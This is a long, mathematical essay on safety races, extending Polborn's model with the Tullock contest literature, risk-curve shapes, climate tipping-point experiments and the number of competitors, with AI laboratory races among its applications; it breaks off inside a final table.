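This problem also arises in contests where players pay for their effort. *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1994) discusses two players who bid for a prize and lose their bids whether or not they win. With an exponent of 3 and a prize of $8, the slope condition is met when each bids $6. But each would then pay $6 for an even chance of $8 and lose $2 on average, so either would do better by bidding nothing.

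Millner and Pratt had nevertheless used the $6 figure as the prediction for a laboratory experiment in 1989, in which subjects spent an average of $3.34. Because the $6 figure was never an equilibrium, this gap was not the bad failure of the theory that it seemed to be. Baye and colleagues show that in the true equilibrium, bidders choose their bids at random and their total spending on average never exceeds the prize. They also show that the experimental results are in line with this equilibrium.

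In that contest, the tempting deviation is a large cut in effort, because a player who drops out saves the whole cost of its effort. In Polborn's race, loosening restrictions costs nothing, so tightening them saves nothing and the tempting deviation is a large loosening. He, Yao and colleagues (2024) note in *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* that when returns to effort are increasing and there are many identical players, an ordinary contest typically has no equilibrium in which everyone chooses a definite level of effort. A race in which loosening is free always has at least one such equilibrium in levels of looseness, because no player gains by deviating when everyone is maximally reckless.

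Theorists often avoid the problem by making assumptions about the curves. In *The theory of contests*, Corchón assumes that extra effort has diminishing effects on a player's strength, which in the Tullock formula means an exponent of at most 1. Each player's payoff is then concave, so the slope condition is enough. Polborn's race needs a weaker assumption, because only upward moves from a common level matter. If risk rises linearly or ever more steeply, the test for small steps is sufficient whenever α is at most N/(N − 2). This limit is 3 for three players and 1.25 for ten. With two players there is no limit, which is why the formula worked for them even at α = 30. Above the limit, the test may still give the right answer, but one has to check larger steps as well.

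Fudenberg and Koh assume directly that the proportional gain from further development, minus the hazard rate, falls steadily as a firm moves ahead of its rival, so if a small step is not worthwhile, a large one is not either. The assumption is reasonable for their two firms but fails for Polborn's ten players. Gan, whose model has three laboratories, checks the equilibria numerically by searching each laboratory's possible choices for a better response.

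## How far the prize favours the strongest player

The gain elasticity A is proportional to α, so doubling the decisiveness of a contest doubles the percentage that a player gains by loosening slightly. To judge whether a given α is high or low, it helps to express it as odds. Under the Tullock formula, the odds between two players are the ratio of their strengths raised to the power α, however many others compete. A player with a 10 percent lead therefore has odds of 1.1^α against its rival:

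| α | Odds with a 10% lead | Chance of beating one rival | Lead needed for odds of 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 52% | 200% |
| 3 | 1.33 to 1 | 57% | 44% |
| 30 | 17.4 to 1 | 95% | 3.7% |

Jia and colleagues interpret the exponent α as a measure of how little luck affects the outcome. In their model, each player's performance is its strength multiplied by a random factor, and the best performance wins. If the random factor follows a particular distribution, each player's chance of winning is given exactly by the Tullock formula, and α is higher when the factor varies less.

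### From a lottery to winner-take-all

When α is 0, the contest is a lottery with equal chances. Loosening safety then adds risk without improving anyone's odds, so the players can all stay completely safe. Maximal recklessness is still an equilibrium.

At the other extreme, as α grows without limit, the strongest player is certain to win, and players who tie for the lead have equal chances. If North and South are both at some level below x̄ and North loosens by a tiny amount, its chance of winning, given survival, jumps from 50 to 100 percent. Because F rises smoothly, North can make the added risk as small as it likes. Even if π were only 0.001, North would accept a fall of about 1 in 2,000 in the chance of survival to be certain of winning, and a small enough step always lowers that chance by less. So no common level below x̄ is an equilibrium.

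A steeper risk curve would make the profitable steps smaller but would not stop the players. A sudden jump in risk at a known level could stop them if it were large enough to outweigh the prize, but Polborn's assumptions rule out such jumps.

### The critical value of α

Between these extremes, restraint is possible up to some critical value of α, which is easy to find when risk is linear. The survival elasticity then equals the odds of catastrophe, which are highest at x̄. An interior equilibrium exists only if A is below those odds, which means that

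α < [N(N + π) / ((N − 1)π)] × F(x̄) / [1 − F(x̄)].

For two players with π = 0.1, the part in square brackets is 2 × 2.1 / 0.1 = 42. If maximal recklessness carries a 50 percent risk, the odds of catastrophe are 1, and restraint requires an α below 42. If it carries a 20 percent risk, the odds are 1 to 4, and α must be below 10.5. Other prize values give these limits for two players:

| Prize value π | Critical α if F(x̄) = 50% | Critical α if F(x̄) = 20% |
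|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 402 | 100.5 |
| 0.1 | 42 | 10.5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 6 | 1.5 |

The lowest equilibrium risk does not jump at the critical value. With two players and π = 0.1, it is α / (α + 42), which rises steadily with α until it reaches the risk at x̄. If the risk at x̄ is 20 percent, this happens at α = 10.5, and the equilibrium risk stays at 20 percent for larger α.

The more dangerous technology has the higher critical value, but competing over it can still be riskier. When α is 30, players whose technology has a maximum risk of 20 percent drop every restriction and face the full 20 percent. Players whose technology has a maximum risk of 50 percent can hold back, but still face a risk of at least 41.7 percent.

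### When only the gap counts

These results assume that a player's odds depend on the ratio between strengths. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared this *ratio form* with a *difference form*, in which the odds depend on the gap between strengths. With looseness as the measure of strength, player i wins under the difference form with probability

e^(kxᵢ) / [e^(kx₁) + e^(kx₂) + … + e^(kx_N)],

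where e is about 2.718 and k measures decisiveness, as α does in the ratio form. If k is 2, a lead of 0.1 gives a 55 percent chance of beating a rival at any level. In the ratio form with α = 2, the same lead gives a 55 percent chance against a rival at 1 but only 52 percent against a rival at 2.

Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, derived both forms from axioms. The main axiom is independence from irrelevant alternatives, which Jia and colleagues describe as the requirement that a contest between two players depend only on those players' efforts. The ratio form follows if multiplying everyone's effort by the same number leaves each player's chance of winning unchanged, and the difference form follows if adding the same amount to everyone's effort does. *New contest success functions* (2014) describes a family of formulas that satisfy a mixture of these two requirements.

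Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited battles under ideal conditions, with a uniform battlefield, full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness. He preferred the difference form where the weaker side has refuges, or where the victor is tired or poorly informed, because a side that makes no effort can still keep something in those cases. He also argued that peace is impossible in the ratio form, because if neither side makes an effort, the smallest effort by one raises its share from half to everything. In the difference form, the same effort brings only a small gain, which may not justify it.

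Polborn uses only the ratio form, but his calculation is easy to repeat with the other. Suppose that all players are at the same level and one of them loosens slightly. Its value of surviving rises, per unit of looseness, by a proportion equal to A with k in place of α. Its survival probability falls, per unit, by a proportion equal to the hazard rate. A common level below x̄ can therefore be an equilibrium only if

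(N − 1)kπ / [N(N + π)] ≤ F′(x) / [1 − F(x)].

The hazard rate takes the place of the survival elasticity because the difference form rewards an absolute lead instead of a percentage lead.

The choice of form matters even when both forms give the same incentive at the start. With α = 2 and k = 2, a small step at looseness 1 brings North and South the same gain under either form. Under the ratio form, each further unit is worth less than the last, and they can stop at 1.35, where the risk is 9 percent. Under the difference form, each further unit is worth the same, and they cannot stop before about 1.71, where the risk is nearly 15 percent.

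The two forms differ more when risk is linear. In the ratio form, the equilibrium risk does not depend on γ, the risk added by each unit of looseness. In the difference form, reducing γ can increase the equilibrium risk. With k = 2 and π = 0.5, two players gain 0.2 per unit of looseness, so they never leave the safe range if γ is above 0.2. If x̄ is high enough, they stop at a 25 percent risk when γ is 0.15 and at a 50 percent risk when γ is 0.1.

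The right form depends on how strength grows with looseness. Jia and colleagues note that taking logarithms turns one form into the other, so the difference form is equivalent to a ratio form in which strength grows exponentially with looseness. The difference form would fit a count of permissions if each extra permission given to an AI system multiplied its strength by the same factor, whereas the ratio form would be closer if each one raised strength by a smaller percentage than the one before.

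### Very decisive contests with and without costs

Ordinary contests, in which players pay for their effort, behave quite differently when they become very decisive. With two players, each bids a quarter of the prize's value when the exponent is 1 and half when it is 2, at which point their bids add up to the prize's full value. Above 2 the formula for these bids fails because either player would do better by bidding nothing, as Baye and colleagues pointed out about the $6 bids in the laboratory experiment. But if one player bids nothing, the other needs only a tiny bid to win, and the first then has reason to bid again, so there is no pair of definite bids at which both would stay.

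*Mixed equilibria in Tullock contests* (Ewerhart, 2015) shows that each player instead chooses at random from an infinite list of smaller and smaller bids. At an exponent of 3, a player bids about 60 percent of the prize 79 percent of the time, about 14 percent of the prize another 14 percent of the time, and less otherwise. A bid between the top two is a mistake because it is too low against a high bid and higher than necessary against a low one. With N players, randomising begins at a lower exponent, N/(N − 1), which is 1.5 for three players and about 1.11 for ten.

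When the exponent is infinite, the contest becomes an *all-pay auction*, in which the highest bidder wins and everyone pays. *The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) lists research races among its common uses. Ewerhart cites a result by Alcalde and Dahm that many contests with a finite exponent have an equilibrium with the same average spending and payoffs as this auction. Beyond an exponent of 2, then, raising the exponent changes how two players bid but need not change their average spending.

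Little of this carries over to a race in which looseness requires no spending, because the limits of 2 and N/(N − 1) arise when players would rather save their money than compete. In an ordinary contest, high decisiveness eliminates every equilibrium in which players don't randomise their bids. In this race, it eliminates the restrained equilibria and leaves maximal recklessness.

One argument from the all-pay auction does carry over to the free race. Bidders in the auction cannot settle on a common bid, because either could win outright by bidding slightly more. Rising costs eventually make a player drop back to a low bid, so the players randomise. In the winner-take-all limit of the free race, players cannot sustain restraint even by randomising. Suppose that North and South each drew their looseness at random from the same range below x̄. The lowest level in that range would almost never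 win. A slightly higher level would add almost no risk and would turn defeat into victory whenever the rival's level fell between the two. Each player would therefore abandon the bottom of the range, and the same reasoning would apply to whatever range remained.

Players in an ordinary contest can also limit their losses by bidding nothing, but players in the race have no such protection. If the value of winning, π, is 0.1 and maximal recklessness carries a 50 percent risk of catastrophe, two fully reckless players each have an expected payoff of 0.525, compared with 1 for certain defeat in complete safety. The average loss of 0.475 is almost five times the value of winning.

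### Decisiveness and what rivals know

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, reach similar conclusions about decisiveness in a model where only the winner can cause a disaster. Two states have different research capabilities, drawn at random from the same range. Each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and its performance is its capability minus its safety level. The difference form then determines who wins. Only the winner uses the technology, and it causes a disaster with probability 1 minus its safety level, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing one.

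A disaster is worth 0 to both states and winning safely is worth 1. Losing to a rival that avoids disaster is worth 1 minus the states' *enmity*, which measures how much they mind losing. An enmity of 0.5 corresponds to a π of 1 in Polborn's terms, and the enmity of 0.9 used in the main simulations corresponds to a π of 9. The states in these simulations therefore care much more about winning than Polborn considers normal.

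The model has three information conditions. Under unknown information, neither state knows its own capability or its rival's. Under private information, each knows only its own, and under public information, each knows both. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that risk rises with decisiveness under the unknown and private conditions, except where risk stays at zero. Cutting safety is not worthwhile when a small improvement in performance hardly affects who wins, but each state has a strong reason to do it when that improvement decides the race.

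For public information, they prove only that an infinitely decisive race is riskier than one decided by luck. In their simulations, risk rises sharply with decisiveness but declines mildly once the decisiveness parameter, which corresponds to k, passes about 20. At that value, a performance lead of 0.1 already gives an 88 percent chance of winning.

Decisiveness also determines whether knowing more about a rival is dangerous. In the main simulations, public information is safer than private information when decisiveness is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. At 6, a lead of 0.1 gives about a 65 percent chance of winning. Unknown information is always at least as safe as private information, because a state that does not know whether it is ahead or behind cannot tell whether cutting corners will help it.

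Under public information, states that discover a wide gap between them compete less, but states that discover they are close cut safety drastically. In the winner-take-all limit, the leader's safety equals its lead in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.9, a leader that is 0.9 ahead can be completely safe, but one that is 0.09 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.1. If decisiveness falls from this limit, close rivals restore safety quickly, because a small advantage no longer secures victory. Under private information, the likely gap in performance is wider, so a little more luck changes the odds less and the states restore safety more slowly.

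If the two capabilities are equal, the same formula gives a safety level of 0 for any positive enmity. Equal rivals in a winner-take-all race therefore take no precautions in this model or in Polborn's, however little they gain by winning. This agreement is significant because the danger comes from the least cautious player in one model and from the winner in the other. If the capabilities are unequal, a state with a large enough lead can still take precautions even when the best performer is certain to win.

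Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the information conditions with cases from the Cold War. In the late 1950s, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built quickly because it wrongly believed it was behind, and by 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed publicly that the race was close, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. These cases make the mechanisms plausible, but they do not test the model, because nobody measured decisiveness in them and other explanations fit equally well.

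### What makes a real prize decisive

A prize is more decisive when research effort leads more predictably to success. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect this when researchers are developing a new version of an existing technology, and the opposite when they must search widely for any approach that works. A single race can therefore become more decisive as it proceeds. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments had a much clearer idea of what a bomb required. The United States then greatly increased its spending and later went ahead with the first nuclear test despite Teller's fears.

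This history fits the prediction, but other things changed besides decisiveness. The United States entered the war in December 1941, which made defeat worse. Growing confidence that a bomb would work also made the prize more valuable. Either change could have made the project less cautious, even if a small lead had mattered no more than before.

Models of commercial research give a rough benchmark for how decisive an ordinary race might be. Jia and colleagues describe work by Baye and Hoppe in which firms run independent experiments and the firm with the best idea wins. A firm that runs twice as many experiments has twice the odds of winning, so the exponent is 1. In a related patent race, where the first firm to make a discovery wins, the exponent is at most 1. These exponents apply to experiments or spending, so using them for looseness requires a conversion. If a laboratory that loosened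 its restrictions by 1 percent could run 3 percent more experiments, an exponent of 1 for experiments would mean an α of 3 for looseness. An α of 30 would require either that luck matter very little or that looseness have a very large effect on output. Gan's model of three AI laboratories includes a fitted value for this sensitivity.

A race that divides the prize can be as decisive as one that gives it all to one player. *Rent seeking incentives in share contests* (2018) calls any contest "winner-take-all" if one player receives the whole prize, even if a lottery chooses that player, and contrasts it with a contest that divides the prize into shares. A player that cares only about its average payoff values a 60 percent chance of the prize the same as a certain 60 percent share. A market in which several firms survive can therefore be highly decisive if a slightly better product captures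 most of the sales.

Guaranteeing the loser part of the benefit, however far behind it is, reduces the extra value of winning, so π falls and α stays the same. When π is small, halving either has almost the same effect on A. When π is large, halving decisiveness (α) lowers A much more than halving π does. With two players, doubling α would double A, but raising π has a limited effect. A is about 0.41α when π is 9 and can never exceed 0.5α, so even an infinitely valuable prize would raise it by only about a fifth.

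Players respond to how decisive they expect a lead to be, and they may be wrong. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid and certain progress can make a race more dangerous than the technology warrants. States that wrongly believe a small lead will decide the race give up safety for an advantage that luck may well erase.

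## How sharply survival falls as restrictions loosen

The danger added by each further step, not the danger already present, determines whether the survival elasticity ε(x) ever reaches the gain elasticity A.

### Risk that no player can change

Suppose North and South also face a 50 percent chance of a catastrophe that has nothing to do with their restrictions. Their chance of survival is then half what it was at every level. Loosening by 1 percent still lowers it by the same percentage, so ε(x) does not change. The lowest level at which they can both stop is therefore still 1.35, but the total risk at that level is about 55 percent instead of 9 percent.

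Background risk does not change how careful the players are, because it reduces the added risk and the expected gain from each step by the same proportion. If the background risk alone causes a catastrophe half the time, a step that used to add one percentage point of risk now adds only half a point, and the better odds of winning are also worth only half as much. This holds for large steps too, since the background risk multiplies every payoff by the same constant (on the scale where a catastrophe is worth 0).

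Some of the risk the American physicists faced in 1942 was of this kind. If a secret German test might have ignited the air no matter what the Americans did, that part of the risk gave them no reason to hold back.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a stronger conclusion for a race in which nearly the whole prize goes to the first player to deploy an artificial general intelligence. A catastrophe harms every player alike, so the harm cancels out when a player compares its options, and even an existential catastrophe deters nobody. In Polborn's model the size of the catastrophe does matter, because π measures the prize relative to it. If the catastrophe became twice as bad, North and South's π would fall from 0.5 to 0.25, and their lowest equilibrium risk would fall from 9 to about 5 percent. The models differ because a player that expects its rival to deploy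 anyway avoids nothing by waiting, whereas a player in Polborn's model keeps the risk lower by declining to go beyond its rivals.

### From steep curves to flat ones

The simplest risk curve to work with has a constant hazard rate λ, so that each extra unit of looseness is equally likely to cause a catastrophe if none has happened yet. The survival probability is then e^(−λx) and the survival elasticity is

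ε(x) = λx.

Players can stop where λx = A, and the least risky equilibrium has a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−A). For North and South, A is 0.2, so this probability is 18.1 percent.

The quantity λx is the *cumulative hazard*, the hazard rate summed over all the levels passed on the way up. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) converts cumulative hazard to probability in the same way, for danger that builds up over time. A hazard rate of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 in a year, which gives a probability of 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. A 75 percent risk corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39. With a constant hazard rate, A is the cumulative hazard that players will accept. North and South would accept 1.39 only if α were about 14.

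In many technologies the first steps are probably much safer than the later ones. A curve with this shape has the survival probability exp(−(λx)^m), where exp(z) means e^z and m measures how steeply the danger builds up. One percent more looseness now raises the cumulative hazard by m percent, so

ε(x) = m(λx)^m.

Setting this equal to A gives a cumulative hazard of A/m and an equilibrium risk of 1 − e^(−A/m), so doubling m has the same effect on risk as halving A. With m = 2 the risk for North and South falls to 9.5 percent, and with m = 4 to 4.9 percent. As m becomes very large, survival drops from nearly certain to nearly impossible around the level 1/λ. The players then know almost exactly where the threshold is, and they stop short of it at very little risk.

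Flat curves are more troubling. Let the survival probability be (1 + x)^(−b), where b is a positive constant. The hazard rate is b/(1 + x), which falls as looseness rises, and

ε(x) = bx/(1 + x).

This approaches b but never reaches it. If A is at least b, restraint is impossible at any level, however high x̄ is. If A is less than b, the players can stop at x = A/(b − A), where the risk is 1 − (1 − A/b)^b.

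When A is just below b, small changes in the contest have large effects. With b = 0.25 and α = 2, North and South can stop at x = 4, with a 33 percent risk. If α rose to 2.4, the lowest equilibrium would move to x = 24 and the risk would rise to 55 percent. At α = 2.5, there would be no interior equilibrium.

Such a curve describes players who think that the threshold could be extremely far away. With b = 0.5, they believe there is a 10 percent chance that it lies beyond 99 and a 1 percent chance that it lies beyond 9,999. *A Note on Probability Distributions with Increasing Generalized Failure Rates* (Lariviere, 2006) shows that if ε never falls as looseness rises, and looseness has no upper limit, the average location of the threshold is finite only if ε eventually exceeds 1. Players whose ε never falls and whose average estimate of the threshold is finite therefore have somewhere to stop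 whenever A is at most 1, provided that x̄ is high enough.

### A safe range that ends suddenly

Polborn assumes that the slope of F has no jumps, so the danger increases gradually from zero just beyond the safe range, and players always take some risk. If the danger begins abruptly, players may choose to stay within the safe range.

Suppose looseness is harmless up to a limit L and carries a constant hazard rate h beyond it. Just above the limit, the survival elasticity is hL. If A is at most hL, two players can both stop at L and face no risk. For example, with L = 1 and h = 0.25, hL is 0.25, and North and South stay at 1. If h were 0.1, they would loosen to 2, where the hazard rate times looseness reaches 0.2, and the risk would be 9.5 percent.

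A more decisive contest can still push the players over this limit, because A grows with α, unless crossing it even slightly carries a large enough immediate risk of catastrophe. Winning for certain would raise the value of surviving from 1.25 to 1.5 for North, but a one-in-six chance of immediate catastrophe cancels that gain. Neither player would then cross the limit, even if the strongest player always won. In general, an immediate risk of (N − 1)π / [N(1 + π)] is enough to prevent crossing. For two players, this is 4.5 percent when π is 0.1 and never more than 50 percent.

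*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a second paper on AI races, models two firms that can both see a safe limit, which rises steadily as safety research advances. There is no risk while the more advanced firm is at or below the limit. Above it, the firms face a hazard rate, which may jump as soon as the limit is crossed. In equilibrium, firms that are level with each other can advance exactly along the limit if the hazard is high enough, but they race past it if the hazard is low.

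The table gives the lowest equilibrium risk for two players, assuming x̄ is high enough not to stop them earlier. North and South usually have A = 0.2, but they have A = 0.6 when α is 6.

| Survival probability | ε(x) | Risk if A = 0.2 | Risk if A = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| exp(−(λx)⁴) | 4(λx)⁴ | 4.9% | 13.9% |
| exp(−(λx)²) | 2(λx)² | 9.5% | 25.9% |
| e^(−λx) | λx | 18.1% | 45.1% |
| (1 + x)^(−1) | x/(1 + x) | 20% | 60% |
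| (1 + x)^(−0.5) | 0.5x/(1 + x) | 22.5% | No restraint |
| 1 up to x = 1, then e^(−0.25(x − 1)) | 0.25x above 1 | 0% | 29.5% |

These figures come from the test for small steps, which is sufficient for two players because ε never decreases along any of these curves. With more players, one must also check large deviations. Ten players with π = 0.1, α = 30 and a constant hazard rate appear to have an equilibrium with a 23 percent risk, but any one of them could gain by loosening 10 percent further. Their least risky true equilibrium has a risk of about 42 percent.

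### What happens when the technology becomes safer

λ does not appear in the equilibrium risk for any of the curves that contain it. Polborn found the same for linear risk, where the slope γ drops out, and the result holds for every risk curve under the ratio form.

To see why, suppose that a safety improvement doubles the looseness at which any given risk arises, so that the risk at 2 is now what it used to be at 1. If all the players also double their looseness, they face the old risk. Their odds stay the same too, because the ratio form depends only on how many times stronger one player is than another. Any deviation that was unprofitable before is therefore still unprofitable at twice the scale, so in the new equilibrium players are twice as loose and the risk is back to its old level.

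For North and South, the lowest equilibrium moves from 1.35 to about 2.70, and the risk there is still 9 percent. (A more realistic model might let both benefit from having a stronger technology.)

The cap x̄ can prevent this result. If North and South cannot go beyond 2, they stop there, and the improvement lowers their risk from 9 to 5 percent. Safety work therefore has its full effect on risk only once the players have no restrictions left to remove, or if something outside the race stops them from removing more.

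Some improvements help more than stretching the scale does, and others help less. Background risk does not restrain the players, so reducing it does not tempt them to loosen restrictions, and they keep the whole benefit. If the background risk that North and South face fell from 50 to 25 percent, their total risk would fall from 55 to 32 percent.

Extending the safe range can work just as well. When h = 0.1, North and South pass a safe limit of 1 and stop at 2. If the limit moved up to 1.5 while the hazard beyond it stayed the same, they would still stop at 2, and their risk of catastrophe would fall from 9.5 to 4.9 percent.

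With a flat curve, however, a safety improvement can increase the risk. Halving b in (1 + x)^(−b) from 0.5 to 0.25 halves the hazard rate at every level, but North and South then loosen about six times as much, so their lowest equilibrium risk rises from 22.5 to 33 percent. It is hard to tell which of these cases is closest to real safety research because, as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* points out, nobody has measured how much hazard such research removes.

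### Why the difference form gives another answer

The scale result does not hold under the difference form. If North is at 1.1 and South at 1, doubling both levels doubles the gap between them, which increases North's advantage.

Under the difference form, a safety improvement that stretches the scale therefore makes loosening more tempting at every level of risk. With k = 2 and no improvement, North and South could stop at a looseness of about 1.71, where the risk is nearly 15 percent. If the improvement doubles the looseness at which any given risk arises, they cannot stop before about 5.25, which is roughly three times as loose and carries a risk of 34 percent.

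The effect is even stronger when the hazard rate is constant. With the same k and π, players stay at the bottom of the scale if λ is above 0.2 and go to x̄ if it is below. Halving λ from 0.25 to 0.125 would move them from no risk to maximal recklessness. With a constant hazard rate, stretching the scale can never reduce the lowest equilibrium risk as long as x̄ does not bind.

Only gaps count under the difference form, so players exactly offset an improvement that shifts the entire risk curve, including the end of the safe range, towards looser restrictions by a fixed amount. They loosen by that amount and face the same risk as before. Under the ratio form, the same shift would make them safer, because a step of a given size is a smaller percentage of a higher level.

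### Known and uncertain thresholds

The steepness of the risk curve depends on how precisely the players know where the threshold is. Economists have studied this mainly for climate change, where countries might together cross a tipping point. Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* argues that when the threshold is known and avoiding it is well worth the cost, "nature herself enforces an agreement", because no country gains by emitting a little more if that alone would bring on the catastrophe.

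In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this with 400 students in Germany, who played in groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to 20 poker chips to a common project. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the other ten €1 each. Every contributed chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every player lost €15. Before choosing, the players proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

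When the players knew that the threshold was 150, eight of ten groups reached it. In each of the two that failed, one person had contributed far less than pledged. When the loss was uncertain, from €10 to €20, all ten groups succeeded. But when the threshold was uncertain, from 100 to 200, contributions fell to an average of 77 chips. Nine groups were certain to lose, and the tenth had only a 7 percent chance of avoiding the loss. Making both the loss and the threshold uncertain gave similar results.

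One more chip reduces the risk of loss less when the range of possible thresholds is wider. An expensive chip costs a player €0.95 after the €0.05 it pays back. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of 100 chips, one more chip within that range lowers the chance of losing €15 by 1 percentage point, which is worth €0.15. In a range of 10 chips, it lowers the chance by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50. Contributing is worthwhile as long as the range is no wider than 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. Within that limit, full cooperation and contributing nothing are both Nash equilibria. With a wider range, contributing nothing is the only equilibrium.

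Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, added three ranges on either side of this dividing line. They kept the average threshold at 150 and compared the results with those for the known threshold and the widest range from the earlier experiment:

| Threshold | Value of one more chip to its contributor | Average group contribution | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who met their pledge |
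|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | – | 150.9 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 153.5 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 117.4 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 112.9 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145-to-155 game had a 30 to 80 percent chance of avoiding the loss. In the next game, no group contributed enough to reach even the bottom of that game's range. Complete safety cost only half a chip more per player there, so cost is unlikely to explain why every group fell short. The theory made one wrong prediction, that players beyond the dividing line would stop contributing altogether. Many of them still gave their ten cheap chips.

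Groups may fail to reach even a known safety threshold if it is expensive. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell ran a ten-round game with 750 people in groups of five. All the groups reached a known threshold that required half of their money, but only 64 percent reached one that required three quarters of it. When the higher threshold was uncertain, only 28 percent of groups contributed enough to reach its average value.

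### How far the tipping-point results apply to a race

The same calculation works for a race. Let the threshold be equally likely to be anywhere between a lowest level L and a highest level H. For a player at x within that range, ε(x) = x/(H − x), which is L/(H − L) at the bottom. Two players can therefore both stop at L, with no risk, if

H − L ≤ L/A.

This dividing line is like the one in the poker chip game. In both games, a wide range spreads the danger so thinly that one more step hardly seems to matter. Both games still have a bad equilibrium even on the safe side of the line.

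A race can be much less sensitive to uncertainty than this. North and South can stay completely safe even when the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.43 to 2.57, about 71 percent either side of its average of 1.5. The students' dividing line was at about 5 percent either side, and North and South would need an α of about 90 to be that sensitive.

Crossing the line also has milder consequences in a race than it did for the students, whose only equilibrium beyond it was to contribute nothing and lose for certain. North and South would start taking a small risk that grows as the range widens. Their lowest equilibrium risk would be about 14 percent if the threshold could be anywhere from 0.1 to 2.9, and 16.7 percent if it could be anywhere from 0 to 3. Far greater risks arise when the players believe the threshold might be many times higher than its likely location, as with the flat curves.

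The experiments also differ from a race in who creates the danger and why. The students' contributions were added together, so a generous player could make up for a selfish one, and those who held back did so to save money, not to beat the others. The experiments so far support the general idea that people respond to the danger their own next step would add, but they do not show how much uncertainty a real race could tolerate.

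Research into where the threshold lies might help if uncertainty is the problem, but players may not want to pay for it. Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues (2026), in *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*, model a population whose members can buy this information before deciding whether to contribute. They list AI among the problems with this structure. Cheap information makes groups more likely to succeed, but expensive information makes them less likely to. The information is never worth more to a buyer than the cost of contributing. When group members share it, cooperation can begin at lower levels of risk.

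Getting players to share the threshold's location would be harder in a race. A player who alone knew that the threshold was at 1.8 could safely move to just below it, while a rival who feared it might be at 1.4 stayed behind. The player who knew would gain more by keeping the discovery secret, even though publishing it would let everyone stop in time.

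## How many competitors there are

In Polborn's model, a lone developer takes no risk, and the danger begins when a second enters. Polborn argues that if the most reckless player's π is at most 1, two competitors are the worst case, and each additional one makes the least risky equilibrium safer or leaves it unchanged.

### Why more rivals can mean less risk

When one of N equally loose players loosens by 1 percent, its chance of winning rises by α(N − 1)/N² percentage points. With α = 2, the gain is 0.5 points against one rival, 0.44 against two and 0.18 against nine. The gain shrinks as rivals are added because a slight advantage changes the outcome most often at even odds, which a player has only against a single rival. A player with nine rivals usually loses even with a slight advantage.

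The player's loss from a catastrophe, 1 + π/N, hardly shrinks as the number of players, N, grows, because nearly all of it comes from the player losing their own life. For π = 0.1, the loss falls from 1.05 with two players to 1.01 with ten.

If a third state with the same π of 0.5 joined North and South, the lowest level at which all of them could stop would fall from 1.35 to 1.32, and the risk would fall from 9.1 to 8.7 percent. North's payoff would still fall from 1.136 to 1.065, because it would win a third of the time instead of half.

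The condition on π matters. The table gives the gain elasticity A for a contest with α = 1, and any other α multiplies every entry:

| Highest π | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players | 10 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.016 | 0.009 |
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.150 | 0.133 | 0.082 |
| 9 | 0.409 | 0.500 | 0.519 | 0.514 | 0.426 |

Polborn's algebra shows that going from N players to N + 1 lowers A whenever π is less than N² − N − 1. A third player therefore lowers A only if π is below 1, a fourth only if it is below 5, and a fifth only if it is below 11. The main simulations of Emery-Xu and colleagues use a π of 9, at which four players are worse than two. The fear of defeat can push π above 1 in wartime, so the result that adding players lowers A fits commercial rivalry better than total war.

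A large π reverses the pattern because survival alone counts for little, and a player cares mostly about the percentage change in its chance of winning. Each one percent increase in looseness raises that chance by α(N − 1)/N percent, which grows with N. The leading example in Fudenberg and Koh is at this extreme because a firm's payoff is its share of a prize. They model two firms but note that their upper limit on how far the technology advances extends to any number. Under the difference form, a firm's proportional gain from a small advance would be k/2 with two firms and 2k/3 with three, so a third firm would raise that limit.

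### What larger steps do to the result

Polborn proves his claim by showing that A falls as N rises. But A measures only the first small step, which is not enough of a test when there are many players. For linear risk, the full condition is easy to write down. Suppose that everyone is at a level with catastrophe probability p, and that one player multiplies its looseness by t, which raises its chance of winning from 1/N to s = t^α / (N − 1 + t^α). The step does not pay as long as

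p ≥ π(s − 1/N) / [t(1 + πs) − (1 + π/N)].

The lowest equilibrium risk is the maximum of the right-hand side over all t above 1. The table compares it with the value from Polborn's formula for π = 0.1. The corrected figures are not in his paper. They come from applying his Proposition 2 to steps of every size, assuming x̄ is high enough for the tempting steps to be possible.

| Players | α = 3, formula | α = 3, corrected | α = 30, formula | α = 30, corrected |
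|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 41.7% | 41.7% |
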